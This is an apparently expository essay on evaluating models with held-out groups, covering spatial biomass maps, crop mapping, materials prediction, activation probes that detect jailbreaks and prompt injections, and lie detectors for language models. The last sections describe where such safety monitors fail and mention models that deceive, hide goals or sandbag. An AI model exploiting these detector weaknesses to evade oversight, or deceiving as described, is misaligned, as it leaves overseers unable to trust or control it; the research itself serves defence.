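Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, argue that such tests answer the wrong question. A map covers a fixed area, so its accuracy is a definite number. If the area has N cells, the root mean squared error is

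RMSE = √[ (1/N) × Σ (predicted value − true value)² ],

with the sum running over all N cells. To estimate this number, researchers can draw cells at random, giving each cell a known and non-zero chance of selection, and then measure them. Sampling theory provides unbiased estimates and valid confidence intervals whether or not nearby places resemble each other. Some test cells will lie next to training sites. That is no fault, because many cells of the map do too. The random draw makes the test cells independent in the sense that the theory needs, so there is no reason to keep them far from the training data.

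Spatial cross-validation tests the model only at places far from its training sites, where predictions tend to be worst. It also removes whole ranges of environmental conditions from the training data. Wadoux and colleagues argue that the method's aim of keeping test sites far from training sites conflicts with its aim of avoiding extrapolation. They also consider the choice of block or buffer size subjective and see no theoretical basis for using the method to measure map accuracy.

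They illustrated the argument on a 928 by 1,642 km rectangle of the Amazon basin, treating an existing biomass map as the truth. They drew 500 training cells, fitted a random forest with 28 predictors, and compared each method's error estimate with the true error over the whole rectangle. They did this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the cells.

- With cells on a regular grid or scattered at random, random-split cross-validation was nearly unbiased.
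- With cells in clusters, it was too optimistic.
- Both spatial methods, clusters and buffers, were too pessimistic, and the buffers overestimated the error severely in all three cases.
- A separate random sample of test cells was unbiased throughout.

The buffer method gave a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy because it deleted every training cell within 350 km of the test cell. If 500 points are scattered at random over that rectangle, a typical cell is about 28 km from the nearest one, and hardly any cell is more than 350 km away.

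A weakness of the simulation is that its "truth" is one of the two maps that Ploton and colleagues had criticised. A model produced that map partly from the same type of satellite data that served as predictors, so the predictors may work better in the simulation than they would for real trees. Wadoux and colleagues reply that the map only needs to have spatial structure. That is enough to support their point about sampling, but perhaps not the size of the errors.

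Their results also partly support the argument they criticize, because random-split cross-validation overestimated accuracy when samples formed dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them. The inventories in central Africa are distributed this way, so an R² of 0.53 is probably too high for the whole forest. The 0.14 may still be too low for the many squares that lie close to an inventory.

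### Two quantities

Both sides can be right because they average the same errors over different distances. Let e(d) be the model's mean squared error at places whose nearest training site is d kilometres away, and let p(d) be the share of predictions made at that distance. The overall mean squared error is then

Σ e(d) × p(d), summed over all distances.

Random-split cross-validation tests a model at the distances between sampled sites, while spatial cross-validation tests it at the distances that the blocks or buffers create. Someone using the map needs a test at the distances from the map's cells to the sampled sites, and someone applying the model to another region needs a test at large distances only.

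Even with the same model and training data, a map's overall error depends on how many of its cells are far from the inventories. Suppose, as in the figures from central Africa, that the typical error is 56.5 tonnes per hectare close to the inventories and 82 more than 100 km away. If 90% of a map's cells are close and 10% are remote, the error for the whole map is about 60 tonnes per hectare. If 10% are close and 90% are remote, it is about 80.

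Wadoux and colleagues want the error on one known area, so they have no meta-distribution in mind. Their remedy, a random sample of cells, needs no assumption about p because such a sample automatically has the right distances. But someone must be able to visit those cells, and many ecological databases are collections of whatever people happened to measure.

### Matching the distances met in use

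When a random sample is out of reach, the formula suggests choosing the folds so that the test distances match those on the map. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation* calls this prediction-domain adaptive evaluation. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, describe one version, k-fold nearest-neighbour distance matching:

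1. For each cell of the map, find the distance to the nearest sampled site.
2. Group the sites into folds so that the distances from held-out sites to their nearest training sites have, as closely as possible, the same distribution.
3. Run cross-validation with these folds.

The folds are almost random if the sites are spread evenly, and more like blocks if the sites are clustered. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), which describes software for this kind of mapping, gives the same reason for the approach, that the test should reproduce the conditions under which the model will predict.

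Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon simulation with four sampling designs: random, unevenly spread, clustered, and confined to a different region from the one to be mapped. Random-split cross-validation was reliable only for the random design and too optimistic for the others. Cross-validation with spatial blocks was too pessimistic when little extrapolation was needed. Distance matching gave reliable estimates for the first three designs. For the separate region, all the cross-validation methods were too optimistic, because the new region had conditions that no fold could reproduce.

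For such cases they recommend limiting both the map and its reported accuracy to an area of applicability, the cells whose predictor values are no further from the training data than those of the held-out sites were during cross-validation. Within that area, the estimated errors agreed better with the true ones. The size of this area depends on the folds. Random folds test the model only on sites very similar to its training data, so they give a high score that applies to a small area.

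The two sides now agree on much. Linnenbrink and colleagues accept that only a random sample of the mapped area gives an unbiased estimate. De Bruin, Brus and colleagues, including all four of the 2021 critics, later studied how to use cross-validation with clustered samples.

### When the sample lacks something other than distance

The formula for p(d) assumes that the error depends on distance alone. *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias* (Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where this assumption fails. Field teams who label crops tend to skip small, steep or remote fields. The researchers used five European regions where official registers record the crop in every declared field. They simulated six documented labelling habits, drew 1,000 labelled fields each time, and compared the estimated macro-F1 with the true value for the region.

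The table shows how much each method overestimated macro-F1 under the habit that caused the largest error in each region. Negative numbers are underestimates.

| Region and habit | Random folds | 5 km blocks | Matched on map distance | Matched on satellite features | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goriška, large fields | 0.192 | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.144 | 0.065 |
| Vaucluse, one pilot area | 0.170 | 0.166 | 0.158 | 0.140 | 0.065 |
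| Hérault, large fields | 0.119 | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.110 | 0.002 |
| Bouches-du-Rhône, one pilot area | 0.111 | 0.031 | −0.035 | −0.080 | 0.048 |
| Osnabrück, large fields | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.024 | −0.023 | 0.001 |

Blocks and distance matching barely helped in the three regions with the largest errors. In the case of field size, an unlabelled small field may lie right next to a labelled large one, so the distances are already short, and no way of splitting the large fields into folds tests the model on small ones.

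The method in the last column changes how much each label counts instead of changing the folds. Zaytar and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell labelled fields from fields drawn at random across the region. If it gives a labelled field a probability q of belonging to the labelled set, that field gets the weight (1 − q)/q. Labelled fields count for more if they resemble fields that the labelled set under-represents. The full method also uses the crop model's predictions on unlabelled fields, but most of the improvement comes from the weights.

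Reweighting cannot help with conditions that have no labels, and it is imprecise when they have few. In a Kenyan dataset labelled with helmet-mounted cameras along roads, macro-F1 was 0.93 with random folds, 0.76 with blocks and 0.61 after reweighting. The last estimate has a wide 95% interval, 0.34 to 0.82, because the weights reduce the 2,478 labels to the equivalent of only 20. The European errors are larger than usual because the team picked regions where it expected the habits to matter. Labelling only fields near roads, perhaps the most obvious bias, caused almost no error in those regions.

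### Leaving out a cluster of materials

Materials scientists train models to predict properties such as strength from a material's composition or structure. Their databases often contain many slight variants of a few parent compounds. Meredig, Antono and colleagues (2018), in *Can machine learning identify the next high-temperature superconductor?*, describe this as a "lookup table" problem, because one cuprate (a copper-based superconductor) in the training data is enough to estimate all the others well. Such a model can only identify relatives of known superconductors, even though it appears able to discover new ones.

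Their remedy, leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation, lets an algorithm form the groups:

1. Put all input features on the same scale.
2. Use k-means clustering to divide the materials into k clusters of similar inputs.
3. Leave out each cluster in turn, train on the others and predict it.
4. Repeat for every k from 2 to 10, and report the median score and its spread.

They compared a random forest with a rule that copies the value of the most similar training material. The table gives the median correlation between predicted and true values.

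| Property | Forest, random folds | Forest, clusters left out | Copying, random folds | Copying, clusters left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting temperature | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Thermoelectric performance | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Steel fatigue strength | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

With random folds, copying the value of a similar material works almost as well as the random forest, so a model can score high there by knowing only which materials are similar. For superconductors, copying did even better than the forest on left-out clusters. When trained without the cuprates, the model predicted that YBCO, a well-known high-temperature superconductor, would be worse than average.

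As with any left-out category, the drop does not necessarily come from a shortcut, because the model may be unable to learn from the other families why cuprates superconduct at such high temperatures. The score also depends on k. For steel, the score's standard deviation across the values of k was 0.37, larger than the median score. In artificial data with three tight clusters, the score fell sharply when k was also three. With a larger k, the algorithm has to split a natural cluster in two, so when one half is left out, the training data still contains similar points from the other half.

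### Leaving out an element

Chemists can avoid choosing k by grouping materials by element. In leave-one-element-out cross-validation, the researcher removes every material that contains a given element, such as magnesium, trains the model on the rest and tests it on the removed materials. This seems like a severe test, because the training data contain no examples of how magnesium bonds.

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests of this kind on three databases, the largest with about a million materials. They left out single elements, whole rows or columns of the periodic table, or types of crystal symmetry. Their main analysis concerns formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. Models did well on most of the tests. When single elements were left out of the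 Materials Project database, ALIGNN, a neural network that reads crystal structures, had an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests. XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, did so in 68%. The tests that left out a single space group, a type of crystal symmetry, were easier still, and ALIGNN's R² exceeded 0.95 in all of them.

To find out why, Li and colleagues checked whether the left-out materials really lay outside the training data:

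1. Take the list of numbers with which the model represents each material.
2. Compress these lists to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items together.
3. At the position of each test material, estimate how densely the training materials are packed.
4. Count the test material as inside the training range if the density is above a threshold, and as outside if not.

In the JARVIS database, 76% of the magnesium materials were inside the range, and the model did much worse on the other 24%. For oxygen, 87% of the materials were outside the range, with an R² near zero, while those inside had an R² above 0.9. When the whole fifth row of the periodic table was left out in the Materials Project, 93% of the omitted materials were still inside the range. Of the materials with five or more elements, 92% were also inside, although earlier researchers had presented success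 on such materials as an ability that emerges in large models.

Two-dimensional compression can distort distances, and the density predicts the error only on average. But the two kinds of test also differed in a second experiment. More training data steadily reduced the error for materials with five or more elements, but for hydrogen, mostly outside the range, increasing the training set from about 10,000 to a million materials made the error five times as large. Most of the tests therefore measured interpolation (prediction between known examples), although researchers had labelled them out-of-distribution.

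### Distance depends on the model

An element left out of the training data can still resemble the elements in it, depending on how the model represents elements. ALIGNN and XGBoost describe each element by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so a left-out element lies between similar elements in the training data. LLM-Prop, a language model that takes text descriptions of crystals as input, treats each element's name as a separate token. It scored well in-distribution but did worse than the other models in most of the leave-one-element-out tests.

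Witman and Schindler (2024), in *MatFold*, found a similar dependence using software that produces many standard splits of a materials dataset. For a neural network that predicts the energy needed to remove an atom from a crystal, leaving out elements was the hardest split and raised the average error to about 2.5 times its random-split value. For a random forest that predicts how easily electrons leave a surface, leaving out elements raised the error by 59%, but leaving out space groups raised it by 133%. The difference may arise because the forest's inputs were mostly properties of elements and contained little about structure. In some datasets, many of the materials with large errors under a strict split also had large errors under a milder one, so they were unusual whichever group the researcher left out.

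Some left-out groups are more typical of the training data than a random sample is. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar materials, reports that highly symmetrical crystals are near the centre of the training data. In several of its tests, these crystals were treated as out-of-distribution but were closer to the training average than randomly chosen training materials were. Symmetry is a poor guide to distance because a slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into one of another class, so removing every cubic crystal still leaves near-copies in the training data.

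Clustering does not fully solve this problem either, because materials in different clusters can share local arrangements of atoms. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) therefore proposes clustering materials by these local arrangements, which graph neural networks mainly use.

A group's name is a poor guide to how far the group lies from the training data, so a researcher has to measure that distance in the features the model uses. A useful baseline is the distance from the training data to randomly held-out examples. If the left-out group is no further away than those examples, a good score on it is evidence only about interpolation, and gives little evidence of how the model would perform on a group far outside the training data.

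A bad score at a short distance from the training data is more informative, because unfamiliar inputs can't easily explain it. The X-rays from hospital C, where the corner marks were reversed, would have closely resembled the training X-rays, yet the model got 90% of them wrong. Distance compares only the inputs, so it can't rule out a change in how they relate to the label.

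## Classifiers that detect malicious prompts

Companies that run language models train detectors to catch malicious prompts before the model acts on them. They use public datasets of attacks and of harmless prompts, each with its own topics, format and style. A detector can therefore score well by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested for this by leaving one dataset at a time out of training, then looked for the cause of the resulting drop in scores.

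### Seventeen left-out datasets

Fomin's detector is a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. While Llama-3.1-8B processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers for every token, or piece of a word. Fomin used the list from the last layer at the end of the user's message. The probe uses logistic regression, which gives each number a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the prompt is malicious. The language model doesn't change, so leaving out a dataset means retraining only the probe, which takes minutes.

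"Malicious" covers four kinds of prompt here: requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training), prompt injections (instructions meant to hijack a model, often inside an email or document the model processes) and attempts to extract secret information. The collection's 18 datasets contain 105,034 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two datasets that share a setup, which left 17 groups.

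The table shows the AUROC over all prompts, first with five random folds and then with each dataset left out in turn.

| Language model | Random folds | Datasets left out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The AUROCs in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points.) For Llama, the chance that a malicious prompt ranks below a harmless one rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. Both tests use the same prompts, so harder test data can't explain the increase.

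Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison close to the held-out gap. The next table gives the Llama probe's accuracy for each dataset, with and without other examples from that dataset in the training data.

| Dataset | Malicious share | Dataset in training | Dataset left out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
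| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Deepset and Qualifire have almost the same score when left out of training. But a probe whose training data includes Deepset does only slightly better on it, so little of Deepset's low score comes from the dataset being new to the probe. The two columns use different prompts from each dataset, and Deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so small differences are unreliable.

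### Datasets with only one label

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label. Suppose a program recognises the dataset of every prompt and outputs the share of malicious prompts in it. The dataset sizes imply that this program would have an AUROC of 0.97 over the whole collection without using any information about attacks. With a threshold of one half, it would label 90% of the prompts correctly. On a left-out dataset, it would have no share to look up. Fomin's probe scored 0.912 on left-out datasets, so it must have learned much more than this program, but its score of 0.996 on random folds could not have shown that.

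Jayavibhav has the largest drop, even though half of its prompts are malicious and recognising the dataset therefore doesn't help the probe predict their labels. Fomin also compared random folds with left-out datasets on five mixed datasets, excluding a sixth that is 95% malicious, and found that accuracy was on average 12.5 points lower on the left-out datasets. Single-label datasets therefore don't fully explain the drop. The probe may have learned cues that separate the two labels only inside Jayavibhav, Jayavibhav may contain unfamiliar attacks, or its labellers may have had a different idea of what counts as malicious. An unsuitable threshold isn't the reason for Jayavibhav's drop, since the best possible threshold would have raised the F1 score by less than a point.

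Part of the drop in the overall AUROC may come from pooling the scores of 17 different classifiers. Pooling doesn't affect the separate AUROCs of the six mixed datasets, which range from 0.655 for BIPIA, a set of prompt injections in emails, code and tables, to 0.994 for SafeGuard. Pooling therefore can't explain the low AUROC on BIPIA.

*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) describes another way pooling can lower a score. Leaving out malicious examples lowers their share of the training data, so the classifier tends to give lower scores to the omitted examples, which should get high ones. When single examples were left out of random data, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.23 instead of 0.5. In Fomin's collection, leaving out BIPIA lowers the malicious share of the training data from 47% to 39%, and leaving out 10,000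 harmless prompts raises it to 52%. Fomin weighted the examples so that both labels counted equally in every training set, which should remove most of this effect.

### Leaving out a dataset or a kind of attack

Fomin also left out whole categories of prompts. The table gives the accuracy of the Llama probe.

| Category | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (2 datasets) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
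| Jailbreaks (2 datasets) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections (3 datasets) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts (5 datasets) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Other tables in the paper give the first figure as 67–70%. The two datasets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, produce similar activations in the model, so if only one is left out of training, the other still supplies similar examples. Leaving out both removes nearly all plain requests for harmful content from the training data. The extra drop of 26.5 points may therefore reflect missing content, which makes it weak evidence of a shortcut.

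Both datasets contain only malicious prompts, so the 44.6% accuracy is the share of prompts that the probe flagged, not a score below chance. With single datasets left out, the probe flagged only about 7% of harmless prompts. What it learned from other kinds of attack therefore carried over to many harmful requests.

The second dataset could also help by supplying a shortcut. If AdvBench and HarmBench phrase their requests in the same way, a probe can learn the phrasing from one and apply it to the other, and the 71.1% would be too high for harmful requests phrased differently. A test would be to add harmful requests with very different phrasing to the training data. If accuracy recovered as much as it does with the second dataset, missing content would be the better explanation.

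For jailbreaks and injections, removing the rest of the category from the training data made almost no difference. Jayavibhav and Qualifire, which also contain jailbreaks, stayed in the training data, so this result does not show that the probe can detect a kind of attack it has never seen. Accuracy also varies widely within each category, so an attack's category is a poor guide to how well the probe will detect it in a new dataset. The probe caught 91% of AdvBench but 43% of HarmBench. Among the injection datasets, it caught 99% of InjecAgent but had an accuracy of 63% on BIPIA.

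### Coefficient retention

Fomin examined a second classifier to find out which features depend on a particular dataset. The classifier's inputs come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. Llama's list has 131,072 entries, with about 47 active for any token. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, stands for a single concept, and they can check this by reading the texts that activate it most.

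Fomin trained this classifier on all the datasets and again with each dataset left out, and compared the weights. If feature j has weight w_j with all datasets and w_j^(−i) without dataset i, its retention is

r_j = min over i of (w_j^(−i) / w_j).

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all datasets, 1.9 without A, 2.1 without B and 0.3 without C. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.15. Its retention is the smallest of these, 0.15, so most of its weight depends on C. A feature with a weight of 1.0 with all datasets, and 0.9, 0.95 and 1.1 without A, B and C, has a retention of 0.9. If removing a dataset reverses the sign of the weight, the retention is negative.

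Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. This cut-off flagged 14 (28%) of the 50 features with the largest weights for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. The Llama figure depends heavily on the cut-off and would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 features flagged for Llama were at least 1.5 times as common in malicious prompts as in harmless ones, so comparing how often each feature occurs in the two classes would not have flagged them.

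A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. Six of the flagged features depend on Mosscap, a set of attempts to obtain a secret password. All Mosscap prompts come with the same system message, and a feature that detects this message would be a shortcut. But Mosscap is also almost the only source of extraction attempts in the collection, so a core feature of such attempts would lose just as much weight when Mosscap is left out.

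High retention does not prove that a feature is core either. If all the harmless datasets share a style, a feature that detects that style will keep its weight whichever dataset is left out, as would a feature that detects a mark every hospital puts on its sick patients.

Fomin proposes using retention when explaining why the classifier flagged a prompt. Explanation tools usually rank features by weight times activation. Multiplying by retention as well moves dataset-dependent features down the list, and it changed the top 20 features for 98% of 1,000 prompts. Nobody has yet tested whether people find the new lists more useful.

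### Recognising the dataset

A probe can use the dataset a prompt comes from only if the activations reveal it, so Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset. It was right for 96.6% of prompts with the sparse features and 89.1% with the ordinary activations, while guessing among the 18 datasets would be right for 5.6%. A probe can also identify the dataset when no attacks are involved. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B correctly identified which of three conversation datasets an example came from 72.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance, even though the researchers had hidden the assistant's replies and removed obvious markers.

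This shows only that the information is available, as with the network that could tell one hospital's X-rays from another's. To test whether the malicious-prompt probe uses it, Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets. Removing them lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by 0.02 points. The dataset directions also accounted for 9.2% of the length of the probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Fomin concludes that information about the dataset and information about safety partly overlap, but adds that this doesn't prove a causal link.

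Some overlap would exist even without shortcuts. The best clue that a prompt comes from AdvBench rather than a set of harmless instructions may be that it asks for something harmful. A classifier trained to identify datasets would then learn to detect harm, and removing its directions would remove a core feature. The results on individual datasets are consistent with the removal of both shortcuts and core features. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on the email injections in LLMail and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

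### Do the shortcuts cause the gap?

Fomin then deleted the 14 flagged features. The average left-out AUROC of the mixed datasets barely changed, going from 0.867 to 0.866, with a rise of 2.8 points on Deepset and a fall of 2.4 on Jayavibhav. The average should have risen if the flagged features had been misleading the classifier on new datasets. Fomin suggests that the classifier uses other features when these are missing, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

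The experiment is not a strong test in either direction. A feature that works only in Mosscap mainly raises the score on Mosscap when Mosscap is in the training data. When Mosscap is left out, the feature already has little weight, so deleting it can hardly change the score on Mosscap. The feature can still lower scores on other datasets, which is what the experiment checks. Testing whether such features explain the gap would also require measuring how much removing them lowers the score with random folds. The experiment removed only 14 of the 131,072 available features.

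Seven standard remedies did not close the gap either. The table gives the change in accuracy on left-out datasets.

| Remedy | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Give examples from large datasets less weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with a milder adjustment | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
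| Balance the two labels within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Remove the 22 flagged features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

These are changes in accuracy, so they can't be compared directly with the 8.4-point gap in AUROC. But leaving out a dataset had lowered accuracy by more than 16 points on four of the six datasets with test sets, and none of the remedies recovered as much as one point overall. Fomin tried a reasonable but not exhaustive range of settings.

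Reweighting can't supply the missing label in a single-label dataset. If part of the gap comes from kinds of attack that the other datasets lack, no remedy that uses the same data can supply them. The failures therefore don't show whether the shortcut is hard to remove or the data lack the necessary examples.

### Keeping the wording and removing the harm

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, obtained more direct evidence by changing the prompts. They trained each probe on one malicious and one harmless dataset, and it was more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two. Then they did the following:

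1. Have GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the malicious prompts with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and length the same.
2. Check whether the probe recognises the new prompts as harmless.
3. Have GPT-4o rephrase these harmless prompts, and check again.

A probe that detected harm would pass both checks. On prompts based on AdvBench, the Llama-3.1-8B probe classified only 20.6% as harmless after the first change and 96.0% after the second. The rephrased prompts were no less harmful, so the probe must have been reacting to the wording. GPT-4o's style may also have contributed to the second result, if it resembles that of the harmless training prompts. Results were similar for two other models and for HarmBench. The probes also flagged 40–80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

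When Wang and colleagues asked the language models themselves whether a prompt was safe, the models were right for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets, so they have the necessary knowledge. A simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases was also usually more than 95% accurate, which shows that wording alone is enough to separate the datasets.

This is convincing evidence of a shortcut in these particular probes. It is weaker evidence of one in Fomin's, because these probes were trained on only one malicious dataset and so could not separate harm from that dataset's wording. Training on more sources appears to help considerably. With Llama-3.1-8B and a single malicious dataset in training, Wang and colleagues' probes detected 15–42% of AdvBench and 8–29% of HarmBench. Fomin's probe, trained on all the other datasets, detected 91% and 43%. The two studies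 also used different kinds of classifier, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference on AdvBench.

### Later tests with held-out sources

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) repeated the test in *Latent Undertow* on a larger collection of 29 datasets, using five types of probe on Llama-3.1-8B. The linear probe's AUROC was 0.998 with random folds. With datasets left out, it averaged 0.814 over the seven mixed datasets. A probe that reads every token of the prompt and learns which ones to weigh most did better, at 0.918.

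Pooling made a large difference here. One probe averaged 0.844 within the seven datasets but only 0.747 when David and colleagues pooled the scores.

The new collection included two harmless datasets in which the language model uses software tools, which Fomin's collection had lacked. The linear probe recognised only 7.3% of the prompts in one and 0.4% in the other as harmless. This casts doubt on an earlier result for InjecAgent, whose attacks all involve tools. When that dataset was left out of training, Fomin's Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks, whereas the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Both results could arise if each probe gave nearly every prompt with tools the same label, malicious for Llama and harmless for Qwen. A high score on a left-out dataset with only one label is therefore hard to interpret without harmless prompts in the same format for comparison.

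In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) computed an AUROC for each left-out malicious dataset by ranking its prompts against one shared pool of harmless prompts, since a dataset with only one label has no AUROC of its own. They then added a short instruction after each prompt to classify it as malicious or benign, and read the language model's activations at the end of the instruction. This raised the AUROC, averaged over nine left-out datasets, by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels A and B helped almost as much, so the improvement does not depend on naming the attacks. David and Fomin do not claim that the instruction eliminates the gap.

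Other groups have reported better transfer. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found that a single direction fitted on AdvBench also separated the harmful prompts of HarmBench and JailbreakBench from harmless ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.941 for each of 12 language models. This conflicts less with Wang and colleagues' results than it seems to. AdvBench and HarmBench are similar, at least in Llama's activations, so one of them is a fairly easy test for a probe trained on the other. AUROC also measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues counted how many prompts crossed a fixed threshold. A probe can have a high AUROC even if its threshold is in the wrong place.

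A test can also include harmless prompts that look like attacks, as *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) does in one of its outside test sets. Such prompts come close to reversing a shortcut based on wording. For *Prompt-Injection Classification*, a small individual project, Behring (2026) trained text classifiers on four datasets of direct prompt injections. Their AUROC was 0.99 on prompts from the same sources and 0.38 on a mixture of other attacks, ordinary harmless questions and harmless prompts that imitate injections. A score below 0.5 suggests that the classifiers had learned wording that tended to indicate the opposite label in the new data. But some of the new prompts were labeled positive because they asked for something harmful, not because they were injections, so the meaning of the label had also partly changed. Behring notes that the cause has not been demonstrated.

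*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security product, keeps near-duplicate prompts in the same fold. This guards against leakage but doesn't test for dataset shortcuts, because the training data still includes other prompts from every source.

### What the score says about a detector in use

A detector in daily use sees mostly harmless prompts, so it has to keep false alarms rare. Even a detector with a high AUROC can catch few attacks under that constraint. In David and Fomin's tests without the added instruction, the Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.917 on WildJailbreak when that dataset was left out of training. With a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 18% of the attacks. Adding the instruction raised the AUROC to 0.961 and the share of attacks caught to 43%.

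Choosing that threshold is difficult without labelled examples from the new setting. In Fomin's study, the threshold with the best F1 score ranged from 0.01 for BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 for Jayavibhav. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. It recommends that users recalibrate such probes and measure false alarms on their own data.

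Scores on left-out datasets still allow a more realistic comparison between detectors than scores from random folds. Fomin compared the Llama probe with LlamaGuard, Meta's safety classifier, at a threshold where each flagged 3% of harmless prompts. The probe caught 60% of indirect injections and LlamaGuard 27%, but LlamaGuard caught 97% of harmful requests and the probe 64%. The comparison is somewhat uneven because LlamaGuard's developers trained it specifically on harmful conversations, while the probe's training data excluded the dataset it was tested on.

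Fomin warns that a small gap does not guarantee safety. Real attackers can see which prompts get through and adapt, and testing on fixed, left-out datasets does not measure how well a detector resists that. The result also depends on the choice of datasets. If their makers used similar methods, the test will understate how much performance drops in deployment, and if the prompts are unlike what users send, the score may be too high or too low. Fomin advises choosing datasets with different attacks and formats, checking how easily a classifier can tell the datasets apart, and having people try to defeat the detector.

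## Lie and deception detectors for language models

A lie detector for a language model should reveal when the model says something it believes is false. Developers could use one to question a new model about its goals, monitor a model at work or investigate an incident. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) distinguishes two hopes for such detectors. The weaker hope is that a detector can be one auditing tool among several, which requires only a moderate signal. The stronger hope is that it can support claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95% chance that the model does not believe it has a certain harmful goal.

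For the stronger hope, the lies that matter most are those of a highly capable model that acquired a harmful goal in training and hides it. Nobody has a collection of such lies, so researchers train detectors on lies they can produce on demand, for instance by telling a model to play a dishonest salesman. A detector in use would therefore have to recognise a kind of lie that was missing from its training data. Leaving one kind of lie out of the training data imitates this situation. As with any left-out category of content, a drop in performance need not come from a shortcut, because different kinds of lies may have little in common inside the model.

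Holding out the topic of the lie instead is a much weaker test. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained each probe on honest and false answers about one topic (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two. The AUROC was 1.0 every time. But all the lies followed the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. A probe that detected only the invitation would also score 1.0, and Nyoma concedes that the probes may have learned this difference.

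### A probe that transferred well

The best-known early result was encouraging. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using two simple datasets. One paired instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained responses to short role-play scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as a trading agent concealing its use of inside information and a model deliberately failing questions about dangerous knowledge (sandbagging). The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

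Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still did not consider this a robust defence, partly because the probe sometimes reacted to the topic of deception rather than to intent to deceive. The reported detection rate may also be too high. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce it only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of the average score of each response. When they corrected the error, the rate fell to 73.2%. The correction does not affect the AUROCs.

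### Twelve ways of eliciting lies

Anthropic published a larger test in August 2026. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. The basic method was to

1. ask a model a question neutrally and record the answer as its belief;
2. ask again under pressure, for instance with the model acting as spokesperson for a family in a scandal;
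3. if the two answers conflict, let GPT-5 decide, with the correct answer and other details at hand, whether the model lied.

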